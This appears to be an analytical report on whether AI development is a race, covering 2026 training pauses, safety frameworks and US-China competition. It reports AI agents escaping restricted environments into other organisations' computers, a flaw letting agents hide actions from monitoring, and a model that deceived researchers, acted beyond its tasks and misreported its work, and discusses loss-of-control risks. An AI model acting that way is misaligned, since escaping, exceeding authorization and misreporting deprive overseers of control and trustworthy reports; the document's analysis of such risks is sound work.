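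Supporters of the idea usually point to the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Meta published its framework, and xAI a draft, in February 2025.

The order of events fits a race to the top, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. Britain had asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and the companies made their Seoul promise to governments, not to customers or recruits. Since then, California and the European Union have written parts of the practice into law or official codes. Anthropic probably made it easier for governments to ask, by showing that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business. That contribution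 is different from winning customers or staff away from less careful rivals.

Frameworks can also spread faster than precautions. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on their preparedness for extreme risks from future AI. Anthropic received a D and Google DeepMind a D−, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies failed (reproduced in Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). The institute campaigns for stricter controls and the grades reflect its judgment, but a critic of the grades would have to explain why it found so little adequate after developers had spent nearly two years copying one another's frameworks.

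Companies can copy exceptions from each other's safety policies as easily as safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals appeared six months after Anthropic's footnote and rests on much the same argument. The companies may have thought of it independently, since anyone writing a safety policy would wonder what to do if a rival ignored the danger.

A better-documented case of one company matching a standard another had raised came in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman, referring to that proposal, said OpenAI would do the same. However, the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had already carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. They found several weaknesses,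 including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Amodei also admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the field. Anyone assessing the race to the top would have to weigh the added influence against the acceleration, and nobody has measured either.

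### Models withheld and training paused

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale is the strongest example of a company giving up a release because of its test results. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had models with similar skills at cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland, it published a 244-page system card for the model even though it did not intend to release it generally. Google, by contrast, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its card. Anthropic still gained some customers and a good deal of publicity, and a limited release also suits a company that is short of chips.

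Most of the year's other cases came after something had gone wrong. During 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training got out of restricted environments and sometimes into other organisations' computers. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. It did so partly because of the escape and partly because early evidence suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the level of cyberattack skill that OpenAI classed as critical. The company later concluded that Astra had reached that level.

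On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which covered higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) and *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) both connected the pause with the incidents. Mills and Sabin also noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

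In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another escape. It then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

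OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI used milder language in a statement that appeared in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

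On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment.

By the end of November OpenAI had resumed the training it had stopped, while Anthropic's delay continued.

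| What the company held back | Since | State on 30 November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Summer | Resumed; the large run restarted on 28 August | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Summer | Paused for several weeks; unclear whether all had restarted | Anthropic's own account |
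| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | About 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access | The Straits Times, The Tribune |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Not released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Gangwar, Bloomberg |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November | Delayed until January at the earliest | Lotz, Amodei's essay |

### Restraint or reaction

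OpenAI's September pause looks like a response to an incident. It began after an escape and ended 11 days later, once the company had closed the gaps it had found, so it is weak evidence that a company would pause over a worry alone. But it shows that competition doesn't always keep a company from pausing, since OpenAI stopped its most valuable work while its closest rival was preparing to sell shares.

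These pauses also did little to delay models that were already finished. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its pause, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run. Any delay would affect later models, which would arrive some weeks later than they otherwise would have. Because both companies slowed down within weeks of each other, neither necessarily fell far behind the other.

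OpenAI came closer to restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted on test results. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade than if the model had come out in October as planned. OpenAI had released three other models in September, which reduced the loss. It also had a commercial reason to hold Astra back, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

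Anthropic's pretraining delay is the hardest to explain as a reaction, because Amodei wrote that it did not follow any incident or credible concern that one had occurred. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical lead on Epoch AI's index. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

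There are still reasons for doubt. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a brazen pretence. A third pointed out that OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much, so Anthropic would lose less ground from the delay than it appears.

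Protecting a model's parameters also serves a developer's commercial interests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company's prospectus attributed a delay in pretraining, apparently the same one, to the need to guard against theft of those parameters and of its intellectual property. A thief could use the model without its safeguards, and could also sell a rival product. The prospectus warned investors that pauses might leave Anthropic behind its competitors. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is poor evidence of how far behind Anthropic expected to fall.

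Anthropic announced another precaution on the same day, which gives a rough idea of how much care a company will take on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make its successors more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Global News attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. Amodei called the shorter period a first step and said Anthropic might lengthen it, so part of the gap may reflect caution about an untested rule.

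## What the term "arms race" claims, and whether it fits

An arms race, strictly speaking, is a military contest between states, so a company that shortens a safety test because of a rival is responding to competition but isn't in an arms race for that reason. People who apply the term to AI usually also claim that one side will win and that coming second would be intolerable. These claims matter a great deal in policy, because ordinary rivalry is a much weaker reason for refusing to slow down.

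Someone who calls AI an arms race is therefore making up to five claims, which fit companies and states differently.

| Claim | Companies | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals are states | No | Yes, though private companies build most frontier AI |
| They compete for military power | Mostly no | Partly |
| Each side's build-up answers the other's | Yes, in several documented cases | Yes in trade measures over chips; unproven for military AI |
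| Somebody can win | Not in selling AI products; perhaps in a race to superintelligence | Only if superintelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage |
| Coming second is intolerable | Not so far | Only on the same assumption |

### Companies

*AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that the leading companies pursue profit and aren't building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. Armed forces buy their models, but a supplier may refuse some of the uses its military customer wants, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

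The companies come closest to an arms race in how they react to one another. Altman's two-week order and the code reds at Google and OpenAI were all responses to a competitor. Biologists use "arms race" for a similar pattern, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. The companies are in an arms race in that loose sense, but this has no implications for national survival.

AI developers have also been able to tolerate losing the lead. OpenAI was still raising billions of dollars months after Anthropic had overtaken it. Google owns part of Anthropic, one of its competitors, an arrangement with no parallel in the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914.

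The companies might still be in a technology race towards AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the existing AGI race as one between mostly American companies and calls the story of an American race with China largely "a fiction".

### Military spending

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied the term to states, using a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. For Wallace, an arms race requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more countries because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign policies. Military budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. Scharre, who works at the Center for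 a New American Security, thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and foreign policy but did not meet the spending condition.

Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. That is a small share, but Wallace's test is about growth, and one year's figure for one country can't show growth or a reaction to a rival. The test could also miss a build-up of AI, because doubling that $5 billion the next year would have added only about 0.7% to the Pentagon's total budget.

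The estimate also predates ChatGPT. Scharre argued that counting private investment would weaken the case for an "arms" race, since most of it wasn't going into weapons. That was reasonable in 2021, but it is less so now that OpenAI has classed the cyberattack skill of a commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical. A government could benefit from such a model without funding its development from the defence budget.

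Even fast growth on both sides wouldn't prove that each was reacting to the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation. In the second case, two armies might both buy drones simply because drones had become cheap and useful. The distinction matters because arms races don't reliably cause war. They are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, and the paper places the American and Chinese competition over AI within one.

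### Haste without an arms race

Scharre still thought military AI could be dangerous. He thought the two countries were in a security dilemma, which could leave both worse off even without a surge in spending. If one army's automated weapons react faster than people can, its rival has a reason to remove people from its own decisions. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a battle in the same way.

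He also feared that armies would deploy AI before testing it properly. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. To keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the rush. The case shows that armed forces skip tests when they are short of time, but not that competition with a foreign rival makes them do so.

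More recently, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI a race. When he ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). This is the attitude Scharre warned about, though an order doesn't show which tests, if any, the military will skip.

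### No finish line, and leaking knowledge

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because military AI has no endpoint. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan compared the contest with the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. In military AI, a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think that policymakers who want this should admit it. Their objection is strong against the space race comparison but weaker against the term "arms race", since the naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either.

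They also argue that a leader who speeds up may help its rivals speed up too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

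Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1. Competitors learned from its release that reasoning models worked, even though OpenAI kept its methods secret. But DeepSeek had probably begun some of its work on R1 by then, so o1 may have influenced R1 less than Arbel and Tokson suggest.

Some knowledge leaks less easily. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. Frontier AI depends on those chips, so a country could lose its lead in methods but keep it in computing power.

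Recursive self-improvement could also produce a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson think this would require each improvement to make the next one come faster. If returns diminished, a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) leaves open whether a lead in military uses would last. Commercial AI might spread these uses quickly and limit the advantage of moving first. But if commercial AI proved hard to adapt for war, existing powers such as the United States and China might gain more from being early.

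### Whether it pays to go first

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argued in TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that even if a race to build advanced AI has a finish line, getting there first might not be worthwhile, because the winner might be the AI itself. In a classic arms race, by contrast, one of the two sides could in theory pull ahead and win, though both may spend a great deal on weapons without either gaining on the other.

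In TIME, she instead described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that somebody else might sprint, and that he should go first because he could sprint more carefully. If the ice is thin enough, sprinting is a mistake even for someone who cares only about himself, as in the two-player games where greater danger made slowing down the better choice.

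Grace claimed only that AI "could be" like this. The obvious objection is that the companies are visibly racing. Grace (2026) called this objection fair in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, but answered that a group of chess champions could play aggressively without being in a tournament. The actions of OpenAI and Google show that their leaders think moving fast benefits them, but the leaders could be wrong.

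### The case for the term

Defenders of the comparison can point to existing weapons. James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, argued that AI has few strategic effects on its own but makes other technologies more powerful, including cyber tools, robots and guided missiles. If so, it matters little that AI isn't itself a weapon. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. This is probably a better example of an AI arms race than anything between the United States and China, because two states at war are deploying the same kind of weapon against each other.

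Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much larger claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about superintelligence. He wrote that the countries that have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). If he is right, this race would have both a winner and an intolerable second place, unlike most arms races.

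Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make the United States safer, because the country could use part of it for alignment research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this would help only if the government wanted to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta a few months later, also compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons. But they wanted states to deter one another from seeking dominance, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They feared that officials in a race would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).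 Their strategy shows that someone can treat AI as a military rivalry and still oppose racing.

All this depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible. For that, Katzke and Futerman argue, superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so a cyberattack could not easily disable them.

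### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept these conditions for the sake of argument. They also assume that governments understand the stakes and care most about survival. China would then have as much reason to stop an American superintelligence project as the United States has to build one, and might attack the project's data centres or chip factories.

They see three ways for the United States to avoid that danger, and find a problem with each. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence was, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that the United States wouldn't have the lead Aschenbrenner hoped it could use to work on safety. Spying adds a further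 difficulty, because China would keep up if it could steal the project's results and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

A project that escaped attack could still fail in two ways. AI that could defeat every existing military and every rival AI would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. If its makers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over China, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

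Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-company game in which each side did best to match the other. They illustrate it with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (On the usual reading, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did. Their text describes the version given here.)

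Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so with these payoffs holding back would require very little trust in the rival.

The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect a race to bring war, loss of control or despotism. A government confident of avoiding all three might value winning alone at 15. It would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so more trust would not prevent a race. The paper is therefore a good answer to people who accept both the promise and the dangers of superintelligence, but not to those who accept only the promise or who merely want to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman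 treat as a separate aim.

A government that knows superintelligence is dangerous might still build it if stopping seems riskier. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers that just as bad as losing control. It will then go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, it would have reason to stop.

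Rendall and colleagues warn of three risks in an AI race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would provoke an attack, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that seemed harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

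### Whether talk of a race creates one

Talking about a race can also do harm when no race is happening. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, which include corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. A legislature might reject a safety rule because it wrongly believed that a foreign rival was racing. The talk could also persuade the rival to start racing.

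Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how talk of an AI arms race could help cause one. American companies tell Washington that the country that leads in AI will dominate the others, since competition with China is one of the few causes that both parties support. If officials in Beijing hear this and believe it, they have reason to catch up or to hold the United States back, and Washington will take their response as proof that the companies were right. Arbel and Tokson call the idea of an AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because they might encourage other countries to take shortcuts in testing.

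Werner's evidence mostly concerns chips. After the United States restricted sales of chip technology to China, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Both moves followed American policy and were probably reactions to it, but they don't show that China was reacting to what Americans said. The fund was also China's third, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the main American controls. China evidently wanted its own chip industry before the controls, though they probably made it more urgent.

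Talk of competition may have helped to produce the controls. CSET looked for descriptions of AI as a competition in more than 4,000 articles about AI, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019. The share of articles with such descriptions peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the description to explain events, but some used it to call for change. The Americans most often associated with such calls worked in the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. They were well placed to influence policy, as Werner's account requires, but CSET didn't measure whether they did. It also counted rivalry between companies together with rivalry between states. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers and executives have increasingly used such descriptions to resist regulation since 2022.

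American policy hasn't always matched the talk of a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing.

A sceptic would reply that the rivalry would exist without talk of an arms race. The United States and China already disagree over trade and Taiwan, and each can see the other's new weapons. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, including China's declared ambition to lead the world in AI.

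This reply is convincing about the rivalry in general but less convincing about a race to superintelligence. Governments can observe missiles and chip factories, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so their beliefs about its military value depend much more on what people say about it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the American account takes hold. If China changed its plans after American speeches, with no new export control or model to explain the change, that would be much better evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy than the chip fund is.

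An arms race doesn't rule out cooperation, though Arbel and Tokson write that safety standards and international agreements are inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. The United States and the Soviet Union were clearly in an arms race when Washington shared information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

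## Is China racing the United States to superintelligence?

People who say that China is racing the United States to superintelligence may mean that China competes in AI, that it wants AGI, or that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build superintelligence first. China certainly competes in AI, and several of its companies say they want AGI. There is very little public evidence of a crash programme, but commentators often treat a strong Chinese model or an ambitious government plan as proof of all three.

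### The ambition to lead

The Chinese government has openly aimed to lead the world in AI since July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to build a "first-mover advantage". According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the government wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, achieve a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and be generally world-leading by 2030.

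These goals are competitive, but they cover AI as a whole, and a country could lead the world in research and industrial use without building AGI. The state also wasn't the only one pushing AI development. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

By 10 March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 strongest language models on Artificial Analysis's index, and only American developers had made more, according to Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

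### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek did more than any government plan to convince Americans that China was close behind. On 20 January 2025 it released its R1 model under a license that let anyone use and modify it. It also published a paper on its training methods, which OpenAI had not done for o1.

The $5.6 million figure that made R1 famous was the cost DeepSeek had given for training V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and acknowledged that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many news reports nevertheless compared this cost of training one model with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which can be used to train and run many models.

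Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January, after DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, then a one-day record, because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, so investors were reacting at least partly to the sudden attention.

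President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump had rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason.

Later analysis made R1 look less exceptional. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. Dario Amodei argued that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly what one would expect as training methods improved. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was defending export controls and his company competes with DeepSeek, but he did compare one training run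 with another. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000.

R1 is good evidence that a Chinese company could follow the frontier closely with modest resources. It does little to show that a state programme existed, because a hedge fund had funded DeepSeek. The government was interested, though. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 was released.

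### How far behind China is

The most quoted measures of China's lag compare different things. Epoch AI reports a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models, but some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported a gap of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

In January 2026, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

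Even if the lag in months stays constant, the difference in ability can grow. When the best score on Epoch's index was rising by 8 points a year, a seven-month lag equaled fewer than 5 points. At the later rate of 15 points a year, it equals nearly 9. The lag is also weak evidence about who would reach AGI first, because a developer that learns from its rivals' published work may catch up quickly but struggle to overtake them.

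### Chips

The gap in computing power is much larger. Researchers who catalogued AI supercomputers around the world in early 2025 found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so the true shares could be quite different.

American chip controls are part of the reason for this gap. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls, issued in October 2022. Washington banned that chip a year later. R1 therefore shows that the first controls had a loophole, but it is much weaker evidence about the later ones. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to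 train it on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

The controls also seem to have changed Chinese policy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued that the controls are pushing the government to get more out of the hardware it has. Its planned national computing network would send work to data centres with spare capacity. Charles Sun of Yale described the incentives to use Chinese chips. They include a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved some data centres' power costs. Switching to Chinese chips may leave the country's developers with worse hardware in the short run, but it could eventually make American controls less effective.

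China's models are only months behind American ones despite its much smaller supply of computing power, partly because followers can copy what worked for the leader, including through distillation. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their largest training runs may use less than five times as much as China's. But if the last steps to AGI require many new experiments, the shortage of chips could leave China further behind than it is now.

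### Who in China wants AGI

At least some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, Transformer reported. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

Chinese AI developers spend much less than their American rivals. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including from its stock-market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Zhipu is a fairly small company, so Alibaba is a fairer comparison. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Meta plans to spend about eight times that annual amount in 2026.

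Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI would be. The usual Chinese term can mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a versatile product more than a mind that matches a person's. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A developer that agrees with them might invest in robots, and would be in a different contest from one that is scaling up language models.

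The Chinese government's documents contain little about AGI. Its main plan for using AI, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), came out in August 2025 and doesn't mention AGI. The plan's targets are for adoption, with AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It describes uses for AI in farm machinery, urban planning and care for the elderly.

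Seven months later, AGI did appear in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. One clause mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Trivium China called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, noted in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that China's top leaders had mentioned AGI in 2023. It interpreted "exploring" as a sign that the government doesn't expect quick results and hasn't settled on one method.

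A forum post headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* conceded that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The government also promises, in a list of brain research projects, to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The Chinese state seems to want research on general AI as one option among many, with no set date for achieving it.

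### Fighting words in the five-year plan

Parts of the five-year plan sound much more like a race. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) reported that the government framed technological dominance as a core national security goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, pointed to military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions" and saw a striking resemblance to the American AI Action Plan. He counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

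The best-known phrase is about seizing "the commanding heights". It appears twice in the parts on technology in the Chinese text of *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual edition. One use refers to science and technology in general. The other is specifically about AI and refers to "artificial intelligence industrial applications", meaning the use of AI in industry.

The five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models aren't on the list, although better chips would certainly help Chinese AI developers. There is therefore a similar problem with MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), which connected the promise with leadership in AI. The Chinese adjective translated as "extraordinary" appears once more in the plan,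 in a passage about adding university courses in AI and chips.

Caixin Global found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, had expected an "all-in embrace". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the five-year plan has a great deal about spreading AI through the economy and very little about building the most powerful model.

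### The case against a crash programme

A state trying to build superintelligence quickly would need to put a large share of its best chips in one place. Transformer reported that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, and the five-year plan largely supports this. The government intends to let the market build and run computing facilities, and to make computing cheaper for small firms. Officials will have more say over where data centres go, and the national network will pool capacity. But a network that fits small jobs into underused data centres is poorly suited to training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together.

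The five-year plan's clause on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters is more suggestive, because they could train such a model. In EUCLERA's translation, the government will carry out feasibility studies for the clusters, while in the bilingual edition it will build them. EUCLERA's version is probably right, since the same Chinese verb describes water projects that the government is still assessing. Private companies would also want clusters of this size, so even building one would be weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

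Chinese policy on chips is perhaps the best evidence against a crash programme. According to the Financial Times, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips before its failed attempt to do so delayed its model. In 2025 they discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed. A government that thought superintelligence was close and decisive would be unlikely to slow its best developers down to help a domestic chipmaker, but it might do so if it expected a long contest and feared that the United States would cut off supplies.

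Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are racing, but on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He thinks they do this partly because they lack chips and partly because the government wants them to.

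Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the risks of race rhetoric, made the argument at greatest length in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The fiction is that the two countries are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, and he considers it dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer makes the same case, but it draws on a paper that the article's writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent support.

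Some claims of a crash programme have also proved unfounded. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

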